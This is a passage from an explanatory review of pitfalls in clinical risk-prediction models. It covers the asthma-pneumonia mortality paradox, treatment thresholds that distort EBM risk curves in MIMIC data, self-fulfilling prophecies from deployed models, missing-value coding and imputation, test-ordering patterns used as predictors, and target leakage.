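*The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) also found a lower death rate among asthmatics. It used a database of all Swiss hospital stays from 2002 to 2010 and matched 2,700 asthmatics who had pneumonia to patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease and entered hospital in the same month. In hospital, 1.4% of the asthmatics died, compared with 4.8% of the matched patients, even though the asthmatics had more other illnesses. The database did not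 record intensive care or the severity of the pneumonia, so it cannot be used to determine which explanation is correct.

Dusemund and colleagues checked indirectly whether early care-seeking explains the asthma result. Patients with heart failure also see doctors often and might be expected to come in early, yet 12.5% of them died, compared with 9.4% of their matched patients. The team takes this as evidence against the explanation. The evidence is weak because heart failure is itself dangerous and because, as the team concedes, doctors may mistake the first signs of pneumonia in these patients for heart trouble.

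Other studies looked at how ill asthmatics were on arrival. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 pneumonia patients, 139 of them with asthma. The asthmatics were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia at admission. They died and needed mechanical ventilation about as often as other patients, although 139 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* (Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues, 2013) studied Americans in hospital in 2009 and found pneumonia in 37% of those with asthma and 47% of those without. Ventilation was also rarer among the asthmatics, at 13% against 23%.

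These results fit the idea that asthmatics enter hospital with milder illness. But *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* reports that Myles and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about influenza patients. In their data, asthmatics were as likely as others to have pneumonia at admission and more likely to have severe breathing trouble, and still did better.

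The most direct evidence on the role of intensive care comes from patients who were all receiving it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, studied 2,469 intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment for severity scores, ventilation and other illnesses, the death rate with stable asthma was still about 35% lower, with a confidence interval from 3% to 56%. Because all the patients were in intensive care, admission cannot explain this difference. For the 17 patients having an asthma attack, the estimated death rate was higher than for those without asthma. However, the study covered sepsis rather than pneumonia, and patients with asthma may still have received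 better treatment within the unit.

It is also unclear whether doctors send asthmatics to intensive care almost automatically. *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* lists eleven COVID-19 studies that reported intensive-care admissions for patients with and without asthma. The share admitted was higher among asthmatics in eight of them, mostly by a few percentage points, and did not exceed about 30% in any study. *COPD, but Not Asthma, Is Associated with Worse Outcomes in COVID-19* found that 17.9% of asthmatics in four Italian hospitals needed invasive ventilation, against 9.5% of other patients. That difference could reflect more aggressive care or sicker patients. American hospitals in the 1980s may have had different practices.

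Another possible explanation is the inhaled steroids that many asthmatics take, which might reduce inflammation in infected lungs. Myles and colleagues thought that steroids taken before admission contributed. Terraneo and colleagues found no such effect among their asthmatics. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* found that steroid use was unrelated to intensive-care admission or death among 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic airway diseases.

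On this evidence, intensive care is probably not the whole explanation for the asthma pattern and may not be the main one. Settling the question would require records of both severity on arrival and later treatment. The case against using the model for triage doesn't depend on the answer, because the hospitals had admitted every asthmatic in the data.

The pattern for chronic lung disease is less consistent. In the Swiss data, patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, died slightly less often than their matched patients (5.8% against 6.7%). *Severity and outcomes of hospitalised community-acquired pneumonia in COPD patients* (2012) reports mortality of 4.2% against 7%, a gap that chance could explain. *Increased severity and mortality of CAP in COPD* (Braeken, Franssen and Schutte, 2015) found higher mortality with COPD in a German cohort.

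### Treatment thresholds

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so the effect of treatment appears as a single number with the wrong sign. A measured input, such as a test result, has a risk curve, which can show more. Doctors often start treatment when the result passes a round number, and the curve may change direction or jump near that number.

Let $r_0(x)$ be the risk without treatment at test result $x$, $r_1(x)$ the risk with treatment, and $s(x)$ the share of patients who receive it. The formula from the asthma example becomes

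$$r(x)=[1-s(x)]\,r_0(x)+s(x)\,r_1(x).$$

In an invented example, each unit on a blood test adds 5 percentage points to an untreated patient's risk of death, while 12% of treated patients die whatever their result. Under a strict rule, doctors treat everyone with a level of 4 or higher. Under a loose rule, the share they treat rises evenly from 0% at a level of 3 to 100% at a level of 5.

| Test result | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Recorded risk, strict rule | Recorded risk, loose rule |
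|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 15% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| 3.7 | 18.5% | 12% | 18.5% | 16.2% |
| 4.0 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 5.0 | 25% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The strict rule produces a sudden drop at 4. The loose rule produces a hump that peaks at 3.7, after which sicker patients have a lower recorded risk. The best threshold in this example is 2.4, where the risks with and without treatment are equal. If doctors treated everyone from 2.4 upwards, the recorded risk would rise to 12% and stay flat. A drop therefore suggests that patients just below the threshold would also benefit from treatment.

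Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind. They combined strict and loose rules with four possible effects of treatment: it flattened the risk, limited it, lowered the test result itself, or gave the same benefit at every level. Every distortion in the resulting curves was either a jump or a reversal of direction. The team then built a statistical test for each type of distortion and applied both tests to the curves of explainable boosting machines.

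In the jump test, they take a curve $f$ with a step at some value and make a copy $\tilde f$ in which a straight line replaces the step. They then compare how well the two versions predict the recorded deaths:

$$T=\ell(f)-\ell(\tilde f).$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the outcomes that occurred. A positive $T$ means that the version with the step predicts better. For a model on the log-odds scale, this works out as

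$$T=\sum_i\left[y_i(\eta_i-\tilde\eta_i)-\ln\frac{1+e^{\eta_i}}{1+e^{\tilde\eta_i}}\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ died and 0 otherwise, and $\eta_i$ and $\tilde\eta_i$ are the patient's total scores under the two versions.

Lengerich and colleagues then simplify $T$ to a sum that involves only the curve under test, arguing that the model's terms are additive. This simplification is wrong because the logarithm in the formula depends on each patient's total score. For example, if the step raises a survivor's score by 0.5, the log-likelihood falls by 0.012 when the rest of the score is −4, and by 0.28 when it is 0. The simplified formula ignores this difference. Comparing the two log-likelihoods is sound without the simplification.

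A second caution is that testing the stepped curve against the straight line on the records used to fit the model favors the stepped curve, because the trees placed their steps where they best fitted the deaths in those records. Refitting the model on 100 random resamples, as the team did, does not remove this advantage. Chang and colleagues also showed that tree-based models can produce false jumps.

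For the reversal test, Lengerich and colleagues calculate the slope of the curve at each step and keep only its sign. They then use changepoint detection to look for a place where a run of pluses is followed by a run of minuses. They count only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range. In the pneumonia data, for example, the curve for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, has a valley around 1 mg/dL and a peak around 3.5. Because the test uses only the signs of the slopes, a long, shallow decline can count as much as a steep one.

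### What the curves showed in intensive care

The main application used three editions of an intensive-care database from one Boston hospital. MIMIC-II contains 24,509 hospital stays, MIMIC-III contains 27,349 and MIMIC-IV contains 76,540. Lengerich and colleagues compared four curves across the three editions. Urea nitrogen is another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

| Input | Shape of the risk curve | Change from older to newer data |
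|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL in the newest data, then falls sharply | The reversal grew stronger from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV |
| Sodium | Low at 135 to 145 mEq/L, higher on both sides, falls again from 150 | The reversal is present in all three |
| Urea nitrogen | Rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL in the oldest data, then stays flat to 100 | The rise shrank |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 faded, and the one at 80 remained |

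The sodium result would be dangerous in a model that guides treatment. Patients with sodium levels above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range, so the model could direct care away from patients with the most extreme levels.

The team also plotted how often patients in MIMIC-IV received particular treatments at different sodium and creatinine levels. Water and electrolyte replacement became more common at the sodium levels where risk fell. Continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for patients in intensive care, became much more common at creatinine levels of 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that such care has lowered the risk of the patients with the highest creatinine, and that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from it.

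The sodium match is fairly good, since 150 is also a conventional cut-off for moderately high sodium. The creatinine match is looser, because the risk is highest between 3 and 5. If the extra dialysis from 3 upwards saves many lives, you would expect the risk to start falling at 3. For urea nitrogen and age, the main figures include no treatment curve, so the shape of the risk curve is the only evidence for a link to treatment.

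### Other explanations for a falling risk

People with permanent kidney failure could also produce the creatinine pattern. Their creatinine stays high for years, but regular dialysis keeps them fairly stable. A patient whose level has just risen to 4 may have kidneys failing from shock or infection, which is much more dangerous. Suppose 30% of the acute patients and 12% of the stable dialysis patients die. If acute patients make up 80% of those at a level of 4 and 30% of those at a level of 8, the recorded risk falls from 26.4% at 4 to 17.4% at 8.

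This is the same calculation as before, with the type of patient in place of the treatment, so the risk curve alone can't show which explanation is right. If intensive-care dialysis lowers the risk at high levels, doctors might extend it to patients at 4, but this may do nothing if the patients at 8 are simply a different group. One way to check is to refit the model without patients who have long-standing kidney failure. If the peak disappears, the mix of patients was probably responsible. Lengerich and colleagues describe no such refit.

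Dialysis patients seem to distort another model, which predicts hospital readmission. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many people with so many visits are dialysis patients, who come to the hospital once or twice a week for care without being admitted.

The model may also be splitting one effect between the creatinine and urea nitrogen curves, since both substances reflect kidney function and tend to rise together. A patient with very high creatinine would then score lower on the creatinine curve but not necessarily in total. Between the oldest and newest data, the urea nitrogen effect shrank while the creatinine reversal grew. Some of that may reflect a different split between the two curves rather than a change in medical practice. Refitting the model without urea nitrogen would show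 whether the creatinine peak remains.

Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data at extreme values is another possible explanation, although error bars from resampling should reveal it in most cases. Dataset size also complicates the comparison over time. MIMIC-IV has about three times as many stays as MIMIC-II, and a tree-based model produces fewer accidental steps when it has more records. The age curve might therefore have become smoother even if doctors had not changed their practice.

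The treatment explanation is most convincing when a jump falls at a known clinical threshold, the recorded treatment changes at the same value, and the type of patient stays the same. The sodium reversal meets the first two conditions. Even there, Lengerich and colleagues write that establishing a definite causal link would require prospective studies, which follow new patients over time.

### When the model itself changes treatment

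So far, the doctors giving treatment had never seen the model. Once doctors use its predictions, the model also affects outcomes, and therefore later records. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that an accurate model can then harm patients while its AUC improves.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor prediction. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people who benefited most.

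Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. While patients with fast tumours receive radiotherapy, overall survival is 50% and the model's AUC is 0.60. When they stop receiving it, overall survival falls to 40% but the AUC rises to 0.71. The predictions separate survivors from non-survivors better because the patients with the poor prognosis now do worse.

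A fall in AUC can also mean that patients are doing better. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone at high risk of a heart attack, that group's rate of heart attacks moves closer to the low-risk group's, and the model ranks patients less well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with one yes-or-no input and one treatment that doctors previously gave either to everyone or to no one.

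| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table follows because only one of the two groups changes treatment. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, so either the better group improved or the worse group declined. You can tell which happened from which group changed treatment.

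The invented asthma example roughly matches the third row. Nearly all asthmatics received intensive care, and using the model to allocate care would withdraw it because their predicted risk was low. They would then die at a higher rate than other patients while the model still ranked them as safer, so its AUC would fall. Monitoring the AUC would reveal this error, but only after patients had died. In the radiotherapy example, it would make the harmful policy look like a success.

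Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then using it has not changed outcomes. If 40% of a group survived before and 40% survive after, either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients survive, so the model would fail a calibration check. A model that led to successful treatment with a heart drug would also fail, because fewer people would have heart attacks than predicted. A hospital that required stable calibration would therefore keep only models that had no effect on outcomes.

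These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, some harmful models had a rising AUC even when treatment effects were moderate, and the increase was sometimes more than 0.1. The proofs do not cover models with many inputs, or hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others. But real clinics use predictions as the example describes. For small cell lung cancer, van Amsterdam and colleagues point to prognostic scores meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

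Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the model put stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in this group, more of them would die without ECMO, and a new model trained on those deaths would predict even lower survival. If ECMO then improved, the records would not show it, because none of these patients would have received it.

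van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model in a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors can see its predictions. The researchers then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Simply comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed over the same period.

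## Missing values and default codes

Medical records have gaps, many of which result from doctors' and nurses' decisions about what to measure and write down. Many learning methods need a number in every cell of the table, so a developer must delete the incomplete records, enter a default code such as 0 or −1, or impute the value (fill in an estimate). With any of these methods, the model can learn a recording habit as if it were a fact about patients.

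### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Values are missing completely at random if this chance is the same for every patient, for example because a technician drops one blood tube in a hundred.

Values can be missing in a pattern and still be called "missing at random", as long as the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded data. Suppose every patient's temperature is recorded, and doctors order fewer urea tests when it is normal. If they consider nothing else, then among patients with the same temperature, those without a urea result have the same distribution of true urea levels as those with one.

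Values are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. This happens, for example, when a nurse takes every pulse but writes down only the abnormal ones.

Write $M=1$ for a missing value, $x_o$ for what the record contains and $x_m$ for what it lacks.

| Missingness | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completely at random | $P(M=1\mid x_o,x_m)=P(M=1)$ |
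| At random | $P(M=1\mid x_o,x_m)=P(M=1\mid x_o)$ |
| Not at random | Neither equation holds |

Deleting incomplete records does little harm if values are missing only because a few sample tubes were dropped. If a nurse records a pulse only when it is abnormal, deleting incomplete records leaves only patients with abnormal pulses. A developer often can't tell whether values are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values.

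### A heart rate of zero

The pneumonia data had a problem similar to the selective nurse example. Caruana and colleagues noticed in 2015 that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and that none had a recorded rate in the normal range. They concluded that zero stood for a normal rate, but they were unsure what the model should predict in the range with no recorded values.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) returned to the problem with an EBM in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*. In their model, the heart-rate curve is lowest at zero, where it contributes −0.04 to the log odds of death. It is high for very slow rates (10 to 30 beats per minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200). No patient has a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The curve is flat there at +0.22, a score the model carries over from the abnormal rates on either side.

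Under the old recording habit, a patient with a true heart rate of 80 has a zero in the file, and heart rate contributes −0.04 to the predicted log odds of death. If somebody enters the 80, it contributes +0.22. Leaving aside any pair terms, the difference of 0.26 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.26}\approx 1.3$, which raises the same patient's predicted risk from 10% to 12.6%.

A held-out test can't reveal the error, because no test patient has a rate between 38 and 125 either. The curve could be at +5 there without changing the AUC. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make similar predictions in the gap, but the predictions would be harder to see in those models.

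If the hospital keeps storing normal rates as zero, no patient falls in the gap and the error does no harm. The error matters if the hospital installs a recording system that saves every reading, or if a hospital with fuller records adopts the model. Most patients would then fall in the gap, and their predicted odds would be about 1.3 times too high. If only some wards got the new system, two identical patients would receive different predictions depending on the ward.

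The best correction would be to collect the true rates, but that is rarely possible years later. Chen and colleagues instead redraw the curve by hand so that rates from 38 to 125 get about the same score as zero. This needs no retraining, but it assumes that the zeros stand for normal rates and that a rate of 40 is as safe as one of 120, and neither assumption can be checked with the data.

A zero can also mean that nobody took the measurement. Caruana and colleagues report that most patients in the pneumonia data have a zero for blood urea nitrogen and that this code lowers their predicted risk. This suggests that doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy. But a very sick patient who has just arrived could have the same zero because nobody has drawn their blood yet.

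### Testing for completely random gaps

Chen and colleagues also use the curves to test whether values are missing completely at random. They give the missing values a code outside the possible range, such as −5 for bilirubin (a substance that the liver clears from the blood), so that these patients get a bin of their own. EBM curves average zero over all patients. If the gaps were completely random, the patients in that bin would be an ordinary sample, and its score $\theta$ should be close to zero. The test calculates

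$$z=\frac{\hat\theta}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)},$$

where the denominator is the standard error of the score, and rejects complete randomness if $z$ is further from zero than chance would allow at the 5% level. For bilirubin, it rejects.

To see how well the test works, the team deleted some patients' ages from the MIMIC-II intensive-care records. In 200 datasets, every patient's age was equally likely to be deleted. In another 200, a random linear formula based on the other inputs, plus noise, determined which ages were deleted, so the ages were missing at random. The table shows how often the new test and Little's test, an established method from 1988, rejected the hypothesis that ages were missing completely at random.

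| Share of ages missing | Completely random gaps: Little's test | Completely random gaps: EBM test | Gaps that depend on other inputs: Little's test | Gaps that depend on other inputs: EBM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the datasets where the gaps are completely random, and Little's test stays close to that. The EBM test rejected fewer of these datasets than Little's test at 20% and 30% missing, and more at 10%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that their test is more reliable when many values are missing, but a rate of 0.5% means that it rejects too rarely. This may be related to its failure to detect about one in ten of the datasets where the gaps were not completely random, all of which Little's test detected. The EBM test's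 advantage is that its plot shows whether the patients with missing values had a higher or lower risk, and by how much.

The score for a missing value can be misleadingly small when most values are missing, because most of the patients in the average then lack the value. If a share $m$ of patients lack the value, their score is $(1-m)$ times the difference between them and everyone else. With 91% of heart rates missing, a difference of 0.44 gives a score of only 0.04.

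A supplement, *Interpretable Missing Values in Healthcare*, applies the test to American birth records from 2013. About 10% of them came from areas that still used a 1989 form, which did not ask for the father's education. Although the values were missing because of the form, these babies had a slightly lower risk of dying than average, and the test rejected the hypothesis that the values were missing completely at random. The areas with the old form probably differed in other ways.

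The same records distinguish mothers whose form did not ask about smoking from mothers who were asked but did not answer. The risk was slightly below average where the form did not ask and clearly above average where the mother did not answer. A single code for "missing" would have merged the two groups. The "not asked" score is likely to go out of date, because fewer areas use the old form each year and the remaining ones may become less typical.

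### What imputation does to a curve

The simplest form of imputation replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded values. This caused the sharp drop that Chang and colleagues found in the EBM's curve for blood oxygen. The input is the P/F ratio, which is low when the lungs work badly. According to Chen and colleagues, clinicians can pinch a fingertip and skip measuring the ratio if the colour returns quickly. In their version of the data, 60% of patients had no measurement and were given the mean of the others, 323.6. The curve drops because most of these patients had healthy lungs.

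The drop hardly affects overall accuracy, because the low prediction is right for the 60%, but it is wrong for patients whose measured ratio is about 323. Suppose 15,000 patients with imputed values have a 5% risk of death and 200 patients with measured values in the same bin have a 15% risk. The model learns the average risk, 5.1%, which is about a third of the true risk for the 200. Editing the curve can't solve this, because both groups get the same score. A separate code for missing values, such as −1, would have kept the groups apart.

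Developers can also add yes-or-no inputs that record whether a value is missing, but this makes the model longer and harder to read. In *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) present M-GAM, an additive model that uses such inputs but penalises the number of terms. They report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods, with far fewer terms.

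Mean imputation is fairly easy to detect, because it leaves the mean unchanged and the developer therefore knows where to look. Chen and colleagues automated the search by measuring how far each bin stands out from its neighbours. For bins of equal width, this is proportional to

$$f_{k+1}-2f_k+f_{k-1},$$

where $f_k$ is the score of bin $k$. An outlier detector then flags about 5% of all bins, and the imputation counts as suspect if the bin that contains the mean is among them. In MIMIC-II, this happened for 4 of 13 continuous inputs, including heart rate, where the spike was too small for the team to notice by eye. A flag means that the imputed patients probably differ from the measured ones near the mean. Whether that could harm anyone still needs a clinician's judgement.

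More advanced methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other values. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the most similar patients and averages their results. MissForest, which is based on random forests, first fills the gaps with means, then predicts each incomplete input from all the others and repeats this until the estimates settle. Both methods learn from patients who had the measurement, so if doctors measured mainly the patients they were worried about, the estimates for everyone else can be too pessimistic.

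That seems to have happened with the P/F ratio. Chen and colleagues argue that the true missing values were probably near 1,000, while both methods filled in lower ones. That figure looks too high, since a healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio somewhat under 500, so the estimates may be closer to the truth than the team suggests. The effect on the model is still a concern, because healthy patients with low imputed ratios pull down the predicted risk of patients whose ratios really are low. Mean imputation does this at one value, but the two advanced methods did it over a range from 0 to 800, so the curve has no single spike that would make the problem easy to see. In the urea curve, both methods left many small spikes.

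The supplement's remedy is to plot patients with imputed values separately from those with measured values. The developer adds a large constant to every imputed value before training, so that no imputed value overlaps with a measured one, and subtracts it when drawing the plot. For the P/F ratio, this showed a much lower risk for patients with values imputed by MissForest than for patients with measured values of the same size. If the imputation had worked, you would expect the two curves to be close.

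### Predicting which values are missing

A developer can learn more about missing values by training a model to predict where they occur. For each of the nine incomplete inputs in MIMIC-II, Chen and colleagues trained an EBM to predict whether the value was missing from all the other variables. The AUC was above 0.84 for seven of the nine and about 0.99 for urea.

Bilirubin was the strongest predictor of a missing sodium result. If a patient had a bilirubin result, its score was −0.4 whatever the value. If bilirubin was missing, the average score was +0.93. This is because hospitals order blood tests in panels. The comprehensive panel includes both substances, whereas the basic panel includes sodium but not bilirubin. A patient with a bilirubin result therefore always has a sodium result, but the reverse doesn't hold, and the AUC for predicting missing bilirubin was only 0.73.

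When blood pressure was missing, the odds that heart rate was also missing were up to about 12 times higher (2.5 on the log-odds scale). Staff who measure blood pressure nearly always get the heart rate too, while a finger sensor gives heart rate but not blood pressure. Urea results were missing more often when the patient's temperature was between 36 and 37.5 °C, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for patients without a fever.

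A model trained to predict which values are missing can't show whether they are missing at random or not at random. In simulations where a linear rule removed 10% of ages, the EBM predicted which ages were missing with 95.6% accuracy when the rule didn't use age itself and 95.9% when it did.

### Test orders as predictors

If doctors order tests because they are worried, the order itself predicts the outcome. In a Boston study, Agniel and colleagues measured how strongly it does so. For each patient and each type of test, they picked one result at random from the year 2005–2006, along with the previous result of the same type if there was one. This gave 8.9 million observations. They used additive models that always included age, sex and race to predict whether the patient was alive three years after the end of that year.

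Of the 233 tests whose presence alone was associated with survival, 211 were associated with a higher risk of death and 22 with a lower risk. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

The team also compared test results with the timing of the tests, meaning the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test. The white blood cell count shows how much timing can matter.

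| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Too low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Too high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Few people have blood drawn at 4 am unless a doctor is concerned about them. For most tests, the timing was a better predictor than the result, but for 36 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements, neither improved on predictions from age, sex and race. The models were deliberately simple, and each used one type of test and no diagnoses, so a model with more information might rely less on timing. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the effect of the hour.

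Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict patients' outcomes from what clinicians do, without test results. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The inputs were basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the tests, drugs and procedures that the hospital charged for on the first day. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. For readmission within 30 days, the AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for the published model. The comparison is rough because the published model covered different patients, from only two hospitals.

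Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such a model could confuse a doctor. The doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor stops worrying, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered.

*Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) shows the same pattern in the records of 297,861 Americans. Measurements of albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1% of the people who later developed functional impairment and 51.4% of the others.

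### Should a model use the gaps?

A missing value can be a good predictor. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes between estimating risk from the recorded values alone, $P(Y\mid x_o)$, and estimating it from the recorded values and the pattern of missing ones, $P(Y\mid x_o, M)$. Its example is a model that predicts serious brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say what they take, so a missing answer suggests a higher risk of injury.

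Suppose 10% of patients have such an injury, and the answer is missing for 60% of them and for 10% of the rest. Out of 100 patients, 6 with the injury and 9 without it would then have a missing answer, so the risk for a patient with a missing answer is 6/15, or 40%. A model that ignored whether the answer was missing would predict 10% for that patient.

Catoire and colleagues explain that a model can learn the risk given the pattern of missing values, even if the values are missing not at random. Standard statistical methods, such as multiple imputation, aim to estimate the risk without the pattern and usually require values to be missing at random. Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) points out that it needs the outcome to do this, but the outcome is unknown when the model has to make a prediction.

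The 40% risk is correct only while the reasons for missing answers stay the same. If ambulance crews began to look up every patient's prescriptions, and the few answers still missing had nothing to do with the injury, the risk with a missing answer would be 10%. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for each routine check. A missing tick might have been informative before the change, but it may no longer be.

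Relying on missing values can also cause errors when doctors' test-ordering habits stay the same. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors who don't order tests aren't worried. Their lack of worry is usually a good sign, but an early-warning system is most useful for patients whose doctors haven't noticed the danger. Clinicians might also mistake the falling score for a sign of recovery.

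BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and, before deployment, resampled the test data to simulate measurements at regular intervals. They found only a minor effect. But they had excluded all moments without a blood pressure or lactate measurement from both training and testing, and old results matter most at those moments.

The alarms may also be changing the pattern of orders that the model relies on. Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that clinicians may have spotted the deterioration themselves and ordered the test regardless of the alarm.

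## Inputs recorded after the outcome

Doctors order a test before they know how the patient will fare, so a model can use the order to predict the outcome. Other inputs in a finished dataset are recorded too late to use for prediction. Target leakage is the use of an input that is a consequence of the outcome or was recorded after it. For example, in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. A patient who takes such a drug usually has the diagnosis already.

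One test of an input is whether its value would exist, in the same form, at the moment of prediction. The form matters because people revise records. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who enters hospital with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Early in the stay, only the pain is on record, but the final diagnosis codes, which staff settle after discharge, cover everything that followed.

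Ramadan and colleagues trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to one Boston hospital. The models' AUC on later admissions was between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than that of published models that used many more inputs. Testing on later patients did not expose the leak, because their codes also came from finished records.

A model trained on finished records, $X_{\text{end}}$, estimates $P(Y=1\mid X_{\text{end}})$, but at the moment of prediction a doctor can supply only the record so far, $X_\tau$. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients die, and staff eventually enter a palliative care code for 100 of them and for 98 of the survivors. In the finished records, the risk of death is 50.5% with the code and 1.0% without it, and a model that uses only this code has an AUC of 0.745. On admission, no patient has the code yet, so the model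 predicts a risk of 1.0% for everyone, half the true rate, and its AUC is 0.5.

Dates in a record can be misleading. American hospitals flag the diagnoses that a patient already had on admission, but staff add this flag after they assign the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend going by the time when the record system stored each value. They also reviewed 92 published studies that used the MIMIC databases to predict an outcome of a hospital stay. In 37 of them, the inputs included diagnosis codes from that same stay, although the databases' documentation warns against this.

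An input available at prediction time can still leak the label if the label was calculated from it. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) give an example in *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of two public datasets for autism screening. In the toddler dataset, the label is positive exactly when a ten-item questionnaire gives a score above 3. The answers are available at prediction time, but a model that uses them only relearns the scoring rule. Earlier studies of these datasets reported accuracies above 95%. Without the questionnaire, the best model in the audit had an AUC of 0.766.

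### Types of leakage and how common they are

Target leakage is one kind of data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types. Four involve failing to separate training data from test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting inputs using the test set, and leaving duplicates in both sets. Three others make the test cases differ from the cases that the scientific claim is about: testing on data older than the training data, putting related cases (such as two images of one patient) in both sets, and testing on a biased sample. The remaining type is the use of illegitimate inputs, which includes target leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide it, because deciding whether an input is legitimate requires knowledge of the specific problem.

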